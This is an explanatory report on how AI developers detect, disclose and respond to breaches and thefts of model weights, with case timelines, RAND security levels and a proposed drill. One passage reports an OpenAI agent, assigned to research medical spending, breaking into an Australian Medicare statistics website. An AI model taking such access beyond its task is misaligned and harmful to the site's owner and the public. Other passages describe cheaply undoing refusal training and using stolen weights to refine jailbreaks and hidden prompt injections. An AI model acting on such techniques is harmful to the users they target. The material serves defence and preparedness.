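In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told staff at a meeting that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, they didn't announce the breach because the intruder had not obtained information about customers or partners. The New York Times reported it on July 4, 2024.

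OpenAI's executives also believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The company did not tell the FBI, which could have tested that belief. Other developers had no chance to look for the same person. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later warned its board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Investors and voters could not consider that warning alongside the breach until the Times reported both.

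OpenAI acted differently when an intruder took customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, one of its suppliers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9, 2025, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on November 26 (DeFord, 2025, *OpenAI Security Breach Exposes API User Data Amid Mixpanel Attack*). Whether customers are affected is a reasonable test for disclosing an ordinary data breach, but a poor one for disclosing a theft of weights, because a thief can take an entire model without taking any customer records.

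### How Bloomberg broke the news about Mythos

Bloomberg reported on April 21, 2026, that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly used a contractor's credentials and information from a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to find the model. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to SiliconANGLE, and said it had no indication that the activity had spread further.

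Two days later, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. But The Next Web later reported that Anthropic had contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. If so, Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by announcing that it had cut off the group's access.

The gap also allowed speculation. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no other evidence. Anthropic might not have been able to disprove this in April, but it could have explained that the group had used a hosted model and said whether investigators had found any sign that someone had copied the weights.

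### Fireworks AI's widening notices

Fireworks AI's customers learned about its October 2026 breaches in stages. The table combines dates from David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) with those in 杨 and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Notion, a workplace software company, was one of the customers.

| Date | Who learned what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials | It began containment |
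| October 9 | Uber learned of the breach; the public learned that an intruder had reached some customers' stored secrets | Uber cut its data connections |
| November 2 | Notion learned that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which contained only artificial test data | Notion disconnected by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on November 4 |
| November 6 | Notion learned that its customers' data might be affected | It began a second investigation |
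| November 8 | Notion received the final dataset and found customers' AI chats in it | It contacted affected customers the next day |
| November 9 | The public learned of the second breach, and that intruders had reached billing data, datasets and incomplete models | Uber filed notices with state officials on November 10 |

Uber's case is the best argument here for warning exposed companies within hours. Someone used compromised credentials to read driver's license data on October 7, a day after Fireworks found the first misuse and two days before Uber heard about it. An immediate private call to Uber might have prevented this without a public announcement. David cautions that no public statement confirms the same intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor.

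Fireworks reported no sign of access to models in its first notice. Whether that was wrong depends on when the intruder reached them, and sources disagree. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early October breach, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links them to the breach of October 24, after that notice. Fireworks could have avoided the ambiguity by publishing a separate list of losses for each breach.

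The disclosures also let outsiders check a security promise. Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, but KIberblick reports that Notion found while investigating that Fireworks had kept some of it. Without the disclosures, customers who relied on that promise would have had no reason to doubt it.

### The email about Medicare

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not contact Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, until September 10, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The first 54 days of the delay may show how hard such an incident is to find, but OpenAI knew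 about it for the remaining 29.

The usual arguments for secrecy hardly applied during those 29 days. OpenAI controlled the agent, so there was no outside intruder to tip off and no thief looking for a buyer. Publishing details of the unfixed weakness would have been dangerous, but only Services Australia could fix it, so OpenAI had good reason to tell the agency privately at once.

OpenAI then sent the notice to a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. The email explained what the agent had read and what OpenAI had found no evidence of, and it offered a briefing. But nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the news did not reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email. OpenAI should have phoned a named official and kept trying until someone confirmed receipt.

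Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Government staff had worried that OpenAI would publish first, which the government and OpenAI could have avoided by agreeing on an announcement date. The government has since set up a taskforce, and the incident has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

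### Writing the first notice

A first notice is useful if readers can act on it before the investigation ends. After a suspected theft of weights, it should contain:

- when the intrusion began, when the company discovered it, and whether the intruder still has access;
- which models the intruder could reach and what those models can do;
- which records investigators have searched and which are missing;
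- what readers should do, including which logs and files they should keep;
- technical traces that other companies can search for, or a contact who can provide them;
- the date of the next update and where it will appear.

Advice on what to keep matters because recipients may destroy evidence while trying to protect themselves. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks two days before it learned that customers' data might be involved. The deletion was a reasonable precaution, and Fireworks could still provide the affected dataset, but another victim might delete the only copy.

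Hugging Face's prompt July notice is a good model because it separated what the intruder had accessed from what the company was still assessing. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese was also careful about the uncertainty, saying that no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage" and that investigators were still working out which other systems were affected. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) described three other government systems as "potentially compromised". A company can make such coverage less likely by naming the systems it is checking and explaining why.

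Vague wording causes the most trouble when a company has to correct it. These examples are illustrative. The first uses the earlier case of a 40-day intrusion with 14 days of network records.

| Vague wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "We have no evidence that anyone stole the weights" | "We found no large transfer in the last 14 days. We have no network records for the previous 26 days, so we can't rule out a theft" |
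| "The incident affected a limited number of customers" | "We have confirmed that the incident affected 40 customers, and we are still checking 200 others" |
| "The intruder accessed incomplete models" | "The intruder accessed about a third of the files of one finished model" |

It is also safer to list everything the intruder could have reached at first, then narrow the list as evidence arrives. Fireworks' notices to Notion instead widened from test data to customers' chats, so each update made the previous one look too optimistic. A wider first list will alarm some people unnecessarily, but it lets people replace their passwords immediately, and later corrections will usually be good news.

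When the facts change, the company should publish a dated correction and keep the old version available. Notion did this on November 12, when it revised its timeline and linked to the previous version. KIberblick, working from the earlier text, had dated the deletion of Notion's data to November 3, a day before the date Notion now gives. Readers can compare the two versions and see that Notion's revision, rather than a mistake by KIberblick, may explain the different dates.

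## What to do once theft is confirmed

Once a thief has a usable copy of the weights, the developer loses control over how it is used. If criminals misuse a hosted model, the developer can block their accounts, limit their requests, turn off features or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists these as the main tools for handling incidents after a model's release, and notes that few or none of them work if the weights are public. They don't work against a thief with a private copy either. The developer can't see what the thief asks the model to do, and can't update the copy.

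The stolen copy also lacks many of the original's safeguards. The filters that check users' questions and the model's answers are separate programs, which a thief can leave out. Training to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid this training in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing time. If the cost rose in proportion to size, doing the same to the model in the illustrative cluster would cost less than $6,000.

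It is harder for a thief to retrain the model with knowledge it never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing harmful examples from the training data can be 10 times more effective against such retraining than adding defenses after training. A developer that left out detailed virology, for instance, has less reason to worry about biological misuse, although a thief could try to teach the model the missing material.

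### What the thief still needs

A thief needs enough GPU memory to hold the weights, plus some for the conversations in progress. The table gives the minimum for the illustrative model. The rent is based on the median price given earlier, $5.45 per GPU-hour.

| | 2 bytes per parameter | 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 4 TB | 1 TB |
| Servers needed, with eight 192 GB GPUs each | 3 | 1 |
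| Servers needed, with eight older 80 GB GPUs each | 7 | 2 |
| Daily rent for the 192 GB GPUs | About $3,100 | About $1,050 |

The figures for a real model are similar. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 TB, according to Forkast. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter. At the same rate, the illustrative model would take up 1.1 TB and still fit on one server.

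One server may be enough for a team of hackers, but not for a popular chatbot. If a server produces 10,000 tokens per second, as assumed earlier, it can produce about 860 million a day. Giving 10 million people 10,000 tokens each per day would take at least 116 servers. Restricting a thief's access to chips can therefore hinder a commercial service much more than a spy agency that uses the model for hacking.

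The thief also needs code that runs the model properly. When Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, many users thought it was poor. The developer shawwn (2023), who helped spread the model, blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. Adjusting a few settings greatly improved the answers. A frontier model with an unpublished design could take skilled engineers much longer to get running, unless the thief also took the developer's code. A state or a rival AI company has such engineers, so this is likely to delay them rather than stop them.

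### Assessing the stolen model's abilities

In the March 2027 example, the FBI finds a working copy of the weights on day 9. The developer should be able to summarize the model's dangerous abilities that same day, using evaluations it has already run. The results have to come from the stolen checkpoint or one close to it, because a model can gain abilities late in training.

Ordinary safety tests are of little use for judging what the thief could do with the model, because the tested model may refuse requests that the thief's version would carry out. The developer needs results from a version that doesn't refuse, has suitable tools and has received extra training on the dangerous task. If it has never tested such a version, it should start doing so immediately on an isolated machine. It can also test a copy reduced to 4-bit precision, but poor performance by that copy would offer little reassurance,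 because the thief may have the full-precision weights.

The next step is to compare the stolen model with models anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities (NIST, 2026), four days before its weights became public. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026). Stealing one of those American models would therefore have given a hacker considerably more help than downloading K3.

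That advantage may last less than a year, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for a single model unless the thief also learns how to build the next one. The developer should repeat the comparison with downloadable models about once a month and end its special warnings once those models have caught up.

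### Warning those who can prepare

A useful warning describes what attackers may now be able to do, rather than only reporting that a frontier model was stolen. For example, a hospital has a reason to install updates the same day if it learns that attackers may be able to turn a newly published security fix into a working attack within hours. The developer should describe the tasks the model completed and how often it succeeded, but leave out the prompts and the dangerous answers.

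| What the model does well | Whom to warn first | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Software maintainers, cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure | Fix flaws, install updates faster, separate networks, test offline backups |
| Helping with biological weapons | Biosecurity agencies, companies that make DNA to order | Screen orders and customers more strictly, watch for unusual outbreaks |
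| Imitating people | Banks, telephone companies, election officials | Require a second check before payments, prepare to correct false messages |
| Speeding up AI research | Allied governments, other developers | Revise estimates of the thief's progress, protect their own weights |

Some of these measures take effect much faster than others. A DNA company can examine suspicious orders more closely within days, but stockpiling vaccines can take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several of these measures but finds little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-assisted threats. The developer should therefore prioritize cheap precautions that would be worthwhile anyway, such as faster updates and stricter screening.

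Time is especially short for cyber defense. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). After a theft, at least one attacker may already have those abilities without the safeguards. The developer should phone the maintainers of the most widely used software first, without waiting to finish its full assessment, and ask allied governments to warn organizations it can't reach.

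### Hardening the deployed model

The theft also makes the developer's own service easier to attack. Someone trying to get around a hosted model's safeguards sees only its answers, and may lose their account after a few suspicious attempts. With the weights, they can try millions of prompts in private and calculate which changes in wording make a forbidden answer more likely. A prompt that works on the stolen copy will probably work on the hosted model too, unless a separate filter catches it.

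The developer can search for attacks on its own copy of the model, as the thief can, then train the deployed model to resist the ones it finds. Such training often changes the weights only slightly, so other attacks may still work. New filters are more useful if the thief doesn't have a copy of them. Before relying on these changes, the developer should test them with new attacks developed on the stolen version. Replacing the model with a substantially different one would protect users better, but the developer may not have one ready.

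Theft also creates a risk for customers who let the model act on their behalf. An attacker can use the stolen copy to refine instructions until the model follows them, then hide those instructions in a web page or email. Customers should require human approval before the model sends money, deletes files or shares private data, at least until the developer has completed its tests.

### Reviewing what else was stored with the weights

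The developer should next list everything else the intruder could read in the same places and decide what each item adds to the theft:

- training and inference code, which saves the thief from having to reconstruct it;
- the optimizer state, which makes it easier to resume training;
- the safety filters, which the thief can study to find ways past them;
- tests of dangerous abilities, which may contain harmful instructions and correct answers;
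- the secret prompts used as markers, which tell the thief what to remove;
- customers' data and fine-tuned models, which may require separate notices.

Passwords and keys found in these places go to the team replacing credentials.

The supporting software can also leak without the weights. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code doesn't contain the model, but a thief who had obtained Claude's weights separately could have used it to build a better programming agent. The review should therefore cover earlier leaks as well as the current intrusion.

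### Release plans and access for defenders

Withdrawing the deployed model does not affect the stolen copy and deprives defenders of a tool they could use against it. Unless the hosted service has become too dangerous, it is better to keep the model available and give software maintainers and security teams priority access.

Defenders can have far more computing power than the thief. If the developer set aside 20 servers, about 1 percent of the illustrative cluster, it could run 20 copies of the 4-bit model to look for software flaws, while a thief with one server could run only one copy. The 20 servers would cost about $9,600 a day at the earlier price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. However, finding flaws faster helps only if people can also fix them. The developer may need to pay engineers to do this, particularly for software that volunteers maintain, and should keep the list of unfixed flaws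 secret.

Publishing stolen weights would give all defenders the same model as the thief, and after a public leak it could add little further harm. But if only one foreign agency has the copy, publication would also make the model available to criminals. The developer should then keep the weights closed, even though this leaves more of the work to a few trusted defenders.

After a theft, the developer may want to release its next model sooner to regain its lead. Shortening safety tests to do so would add a new risk to the one the theft created. If investigators still don't know how the thief got in, the thief could also take the next model the same way.

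### How NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaked

Three public leaks show how quickly model files can spread and how little a company can do afterwards. The leaked models were far less capable than today's frontier models, so the leaks are weak evidence of the harm a theft would cause now.

On October 6, 2022, intruders breached NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images, and its source code and image models soon appeared online. Almost eight weeks later its owner, Anlatan (2022), asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a project that linked to the leaked models and included some of NovelAI's own server code. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before, and it had to list more than 20 copies of the project individually.

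Takedown notices are harder to use against models that other people build from leaked files, because a company may have to show where a modified model came from before a website will remove it. For example, a Hugging Face post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, alleges that a popular later image model used NovelAI's files, though this is unproven.

LLaMA spread faster. In February 2023, Meta began sending download links to approved researchers. About a week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted the model through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. According to shawwn, who publicized the leak, the leaker had accidentally included a working link to Meta's servers. Meta disabled the link within two hours of shawwn publicizing it. About 90 minutes after deciding to restore access, shawwn had copied the files to a cloud service that didn't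 charge for downloads.

A 1 TB copy of the illustrative model would take about 76 minutes to download at 220 MB per second, the speed Meta's direct link provided, so the model's size would not prevent a public leak.

On March 20, Meta asked GitHub to remove shawwn's download program. GitHub applied the request to all 403 connected projects because the network had more than 100 and Meta alleged that most or all of the copies infringed its rights, according to GitHub's introduction to Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023). This was much more efficient than Anlatan's list, but it did not remove the weights from BitTorrent or people's computers.

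The leak also led two US senators to ask Meta in June how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track and remove copies (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). The following month, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a compressed 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral and did not demand the model's removal. Other users converted the compressed files into a format suitable for further training and built new models from them. Mistral could respond so mildly because the model was old and the company had built it on Llama 2, but the same response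 would be too risky for a developer whose stolen model could help people build weapons.

Meta and Mistral both had ways to trace who leaked their weights. Meta could compare the exposed link with the ones it had sent out, and Mistral's leaked copy had a watermark. Neither method could recover the weights, but a developer that gives each outside tester a separate link and an individually marked copy can identify which recipient to investigate.

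### Limiting the use of the stolen copy

The measures that work against a public leak rarely work against a state that keeps its copy secret.

| Measure | Against a public leak | Against a secret state copy |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown requests | Make the files harder for casual users to find | No effect |
| Lawsuits | Can stop an identifiable company from selling the model | Little effect |
| Pressure on hosting and cloud companies | Can close large public services | Useful only if the state rents machines from them |
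| Sanctions and chip controls | Little effect on anonymous users | Can make large-scale use slower and more expensive |
| Seizure or covert deletion | Too late once many people have copies | Might work early, if an agency finds every copy |

Takedown requests are worth sending within the first hour, while there may still be few copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal from major websites a significant barrier for many casual users, but not for motivated ones. American copyright law gives websites a standard procedure for removal, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because a training program, not a person, sets their values. The uploader can also dispute the request, and the developer may then have to sue to keep the files offline.

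Trade-secret law may be a better basis for a lawsuit. An American court can order a company to stop using stolen weights and pay damages, and in extraordinary cases it can order a seizure without warning the defendant. The developer should act quickly, because it is harder to argue that the weights are secret once thousands of people have downloaded them. A lawsuit against a foreign government would usually fail because states have broad immunity, and the developer might also have to reveal evidence that its own government wants kept secret.

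Cloud companies can search for files whose hashes match those of the stolen files, but this finds only exact copies. Checking the number and size of the model's layers is more reliable, but requires access to customers' private files. A public chatbot that runs on the stolen model is therefore easier to act against than a private copy on a rented server.

In November 2026, the American government tightened its control of computing power with a rule meant to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule also restricts chip sales to outside data centers in countries under an arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). This could hinder a company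 that needs 116 servers to offer a stolen model to the public, but a spy agency that needs only one to three servers probably already has them.

Sanctions can also restrict a thief's access to technology and money, but governments may take months to impose them. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) proposes adding Chinese companies accused of distillation to the Entity List, a US list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that five weeks after three US agencies named six such companies, the government had not listed any of them over the accusations. The government might act faster after a confirmed theft of weights, but the developer should not count on that.

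A thief could also modify the model and release it as its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese downloadable models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Once businesses had built products on a stolen model, banning it would affect them as well as the thief. The developer should therefore test new models for signs of its own weights as soon as they are released.

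Only a government can lawfully try to delete a copy from a foreign server, and it can rarely be sure that the thief has no other copies. If a criminal offers to delete the weights for money, the developer can't verify the deletion, and paying a sanctioned group may be illegal. If a state keeps its copy on an isolated network, threats of retaliation may discourage it from using the model in attacks, but only if investigators could recognize those attacks and establish who was responsible.

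## Judging whether a developer is ready

Much of what limits the damage from a theft has to be in place beforehand, including complete logs, a list of every copy of the weights and staff on call at night. A customer, a regulator or the developer's own board can check for these. But the best-known ratings measure how hard the weights are to steal or how much a company has published about its safety practices, not how well it would respond to a theft.

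### RAND's five security levels

RAND sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. A developer at one level must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring it adds | Response measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of which account accessed the weights and when | Staff who can contain a simple breach and search the logs |
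| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Logs that nobody can edit, and tracking of weight copies | Written procedures, funding, a team on call at all hours and reports to the police |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Automatic alarms for unusual activity, and frequent searches for intruders | Decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that prevents changes to logs, and an alert for any unfamiliar communication | Regular attempts by the company to smuggle out its own weights |
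| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nothing further | Nothing further |

The last column is short because RAND focused on preventing theft and left out planning for the aftermath. Its response measures have no deadlines, so a developer could meet level 4 and still need two days to work out who had read a checkpoint. RAND also offers the levels as guidance, not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what would stop state hackers, and many thought decoys were ineffective.

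Strong prevention makes an investigation easier. At level 3, RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, which leaves fewer accounts to examine. At level 4, hardware limits how much data can leave the protected machines each year, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the 1 TB copy in the illustrative cluster, that would be 50 GB a year, so stealing all of it would take 20 years instead of minutes.

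RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national program to reach it.

### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish their security levels, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI. Outsiders have to estimate the levels. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. The security reviews reported in 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, though Anthropic disputes them. If both estimates are right, the companies have moved up the scale slowly, but one former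 employee's guess is a weak baseline for measuring progress.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies, but its grades are of little use for judging weight security. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges it can't assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

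*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at security promises. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI studied 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, while the median was 18. A framework that matched the best company's score on every criterion would have reached 51.

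Scores for protecting the weights ranged from 0 percent for xAI and Naver to 74 percent for Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages of details such as the names of its encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40 percent each. Only these two mentioned outside checks on whether their protections were sufficient, and both scored 25 percent for this. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they rated the companies' documents rather than their practices. Amazon's score therefore shows that it wrote down more than the others, and a company with a low score may have good defenses that it keeps secret. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

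### What companies promise about incidents

Weight security is a standard part of these frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists it among the elements shared by 12 company policies. Companies have been vaguer about incident response. A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press, which was about the misuse of hosted models rather than theft, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no clear, detailed plan for incidents after a model's release. Anthropic had committed to developing procedures but gave few details.

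The Future of Life Institute's survey is more recent. It asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place:

- a tested way to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours;
- a tested way to restrict what a model can do;
- a full live drill in the past 12 months;
- a written plan with a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster;
- contacts in government who are available around the clock.

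The table sets the answers beside what Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' 2025 frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

| Company | Weight protection in its 2025 framework | Answer about emergency measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed for its second safety level, but only broad aims for the third | Referred to its published policies |
| OpenAI | Detailed for models with "High" capabilities, but not for "Critical" ones | Described written plans, on-call staff and a way to restore earlier models, but no live drill |
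| Google DeepMind | Uses RAND's levels and gives reasons for each | No published answer |
| Meta | Limits access to its riskiest models to a few experts, with little other detail | No published answer |
| Z.ai | No published framework | Claimed all five measures |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most complete answer but received a D- overall. The Future of Life Institute could not verify the answer, so nobody outside the company knows what the drill involved or what went wrong in it. OpenAI's answer is better evidence on one point because it cites a specific event, the company's 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. But none of the five measures involves finding copies of the weights or searching logs.

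Companies don't always keep their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), a document describing a model and its test results. The researchers left model cards out of their ratings because each card describes one model at one time, and the level of detail varies even within a company. A developer could make its system cards and risk reports more useful by including the date and result of its last drill.

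### Stated, rehearsed and tested plans

A plan is stated if it exists only on paper, rehearsed if responders have talked it through or practiced it knowing it was an exercise, and tested if someone has measured how it performed in a real incident or surprise drill. Rehearsals are a good way to find missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities. Only a test can show whether an engineer will block a machine at 03:00, or whether the logs contain what investigators need.

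Few exercises are public. CISA held its first exercise on an AI cyber incident in June 2024 (covered by SecurityWeek). More than 50 experts from government and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, discussed how they would handle an attack on a system that used AI. A second exercise that September dealt with an attack in the financial sector. CISA used the lessons in its 2025 playbook for voluntary information sharing, but did not publish how well any company performed. Both were tabletop exercises, and neither appears to have centered on stolen weights.

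Real incidents are a harder test of readiness than a developer's own account of its preparations. In spring 2026, OpenAI told the institute about its written plans and on-call staff, but that June its staff let a suspicious test continue after the first alert.

### Whether most developers are unprepared

Most of the low ratings measure what companies publish, and companies have good reasons to keep their alarm thresholds and the locations of their weights secret. A low rating is therefore weaker evidence that a developer is unprepared than it appears.

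The companies' public replies don't help much either. The American Bazaar collected responses to an earlier critical study of AI safety. OpenAI said it invested heavily in safety research and tested its models rigorously. Google DeepMind said its safety work would keep pace with its models' capabilities. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". None of these replies includes a figure an outsider could check, such as how long the company needs to revoke access.

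The claim is well supported for thefts by the most capable states, since the 2026 reviews placed even two leading companies far below level 5. For thefts by criminals or insiders, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that no developer has publicly demonstrated its readiness. Timed tests would help settle whether developers are ready.

### Six questions for an assessor

An assessor can learn more from six measurements than from a long policy document. The targets are illustrative.

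| Question | How to check the answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it take to list every copy of a named checkpoint? | Hide an extra copy beforehand and see whether the list includes it | 1 hour |
| Who read it in the last 90 days? | Arrange a read two months earlier and see whether staff find it | 4 hours |
| How quickly can the company revoke all access? | Have test accounts in every system try to read a file each minute until all of them fail | 15 minutes |
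| Can someone stop a training run at night? | Phone the on-call engineer without warning at 03:00 | 30 minutes |
| How quickly can someone block a machine's outside traffic? | Time it on a test machine | 5 minutes |
| How far back do network records go for every machine that can read the weights? | Ask for a record from the earliest day | 1 year |

The assessor should choose the checkpoint, preferably an old one that few people remember. For the second question, "we have no read logs for the first 60 days" is a better answer than a list presented as complete but with names missing, though the company still misses the target. The 30-minute target for stopping a run is tight, because under the illustrative decision rights the decision alone can take 25 minutes if the incident lead and the head of training are both unreachable.

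One successful test is weak evidence that a developer is ready. If staff stop the run in time in all of ten surprise tests, the assessor can be 95 percent confident only that they would fail less than about 26 percent of the time. After 30 successes in 30 tests, that limit falls to about 10 percent.

### A one-day drill

A drill can combine these measurements with a simulated theft. The organizers should come from outside the security team, and only they, the chief executive, a lawyer and a contact at any cloud provider should know the date.

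Four months before the drill on the illustrative cluster, the organizers create a dummy checkpoint of 2,048 files containing 4 TB of random numbers, and register it like a real one. They put a second copy in the archive and a third on an inference server. Two months later, a contractor's account reads the dummy. The organizers also give their pretend intruder two credentials, and turn off network logging on a server they have set aside for the drill. The day then goes as follows:

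1. At 03:00 the intruder's service account reads all 2,048 files from one server, which takes about 80 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.
2. At 03:05 the intruder starts sending a 1 TB file at 1 gigabit per second to an outside address that the organizers own.
3. At 04:00 an organizer phones the on-call engineer to report possible sabotage of a test training job on 64 servers.
4. At 09:00 the assessor asks for every copy of the dummy and everyone who has read it. If nobody has noticed the transfer, which would have finished at 05:18, the assessor reports it as an outside tip.
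5. At 13:00 the incident lead orders staff to remove all the intruder's remaining access.
6. At 16:00 the responders present their conclusions, and the organizers reveal what they planted.

During the drill, calls to the FBI, regulators and customers go to an organizer who plays those parts. Everyone needs an agreed phrase that ends the drill if a real incident begins. The 64 idle servers cost about $1,280 an hour. Staff may hesitate more to stop a real training run, so the company could also practice stopping one for half an hour each year, at a cost of about $20,000.

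| Task | Full points | Half points | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the transfer | Less than 100 GB leaves | Less than 500 GB leaves | 20 |
| List the copies | All three within an hour | Two within an hour, or all three within four | 16 |
| Identify the readers | Both accounts within four hours | One account within four hours | 16 |
| Remove access | Both credentials stop working within 15 minutes of the order | Both stop within two hours | 16 |
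| Report the result | The right amount of data, and the gap in the logs | The right amount only | 16 |
| Stop the test job | Within 30 minutes | Within an hour | 8 |
| Preserve evidence | The server's memory and its logs | One of the two | 8 |

Suppose the responders block the transfer at 03:40, after about 260 GB has left, and score 10 points. They find two copies within an hour (8) and both readers by noon (16), stop the test job in 22 minutes (8), and report the result correctly (16). They save the logs, but an automatic repair restarts the server before anyone copies its memory (4). They miss the second credential, which still works that evening (0). The total is a seemingly acceptable 62 out of 100, even though the intruder could return that night. A pass should require at least half the points for blocking the transfer and for removing access, whatever the total.

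Transfer speed also affects the score. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole file would have left by 03:19, so the organizers should vary the speed between drills.

Typical failures include overlooking credentials, as at Cloudflare, and overlooking checkpoints, as at OpenAI. Responders may also accept the first innocent explanation, or report "no evidence of theft" without mentioning that a server kept no network records.

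### Who could check

A company's own staff can repeat the timed measurements every month and know where old copies tend to accumulate. But they may avoid tests they expect to fail, particularly if the results go to the managers who set their budgets. Sending the results directly to the board would reduce that problem.

Hired testers are more independent. RAND calls for an outside review from level 2 upward. At level 3 it recommends an elite team with employee credentials and access to the company's code, and at level 4 a team with experience of foreign intelligence services. However, the company that pays the testers can tell them not to test the archive or the inference servers, so their report should list everything they were not allowed to test.

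Insurers can charge more, or refuse coverage, if a developer fails a drill. But they are concerned only with the losses they insure, and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Government agencies know the most about how state hackers work and could imitate them in a test, but these agencies have few people to spare.

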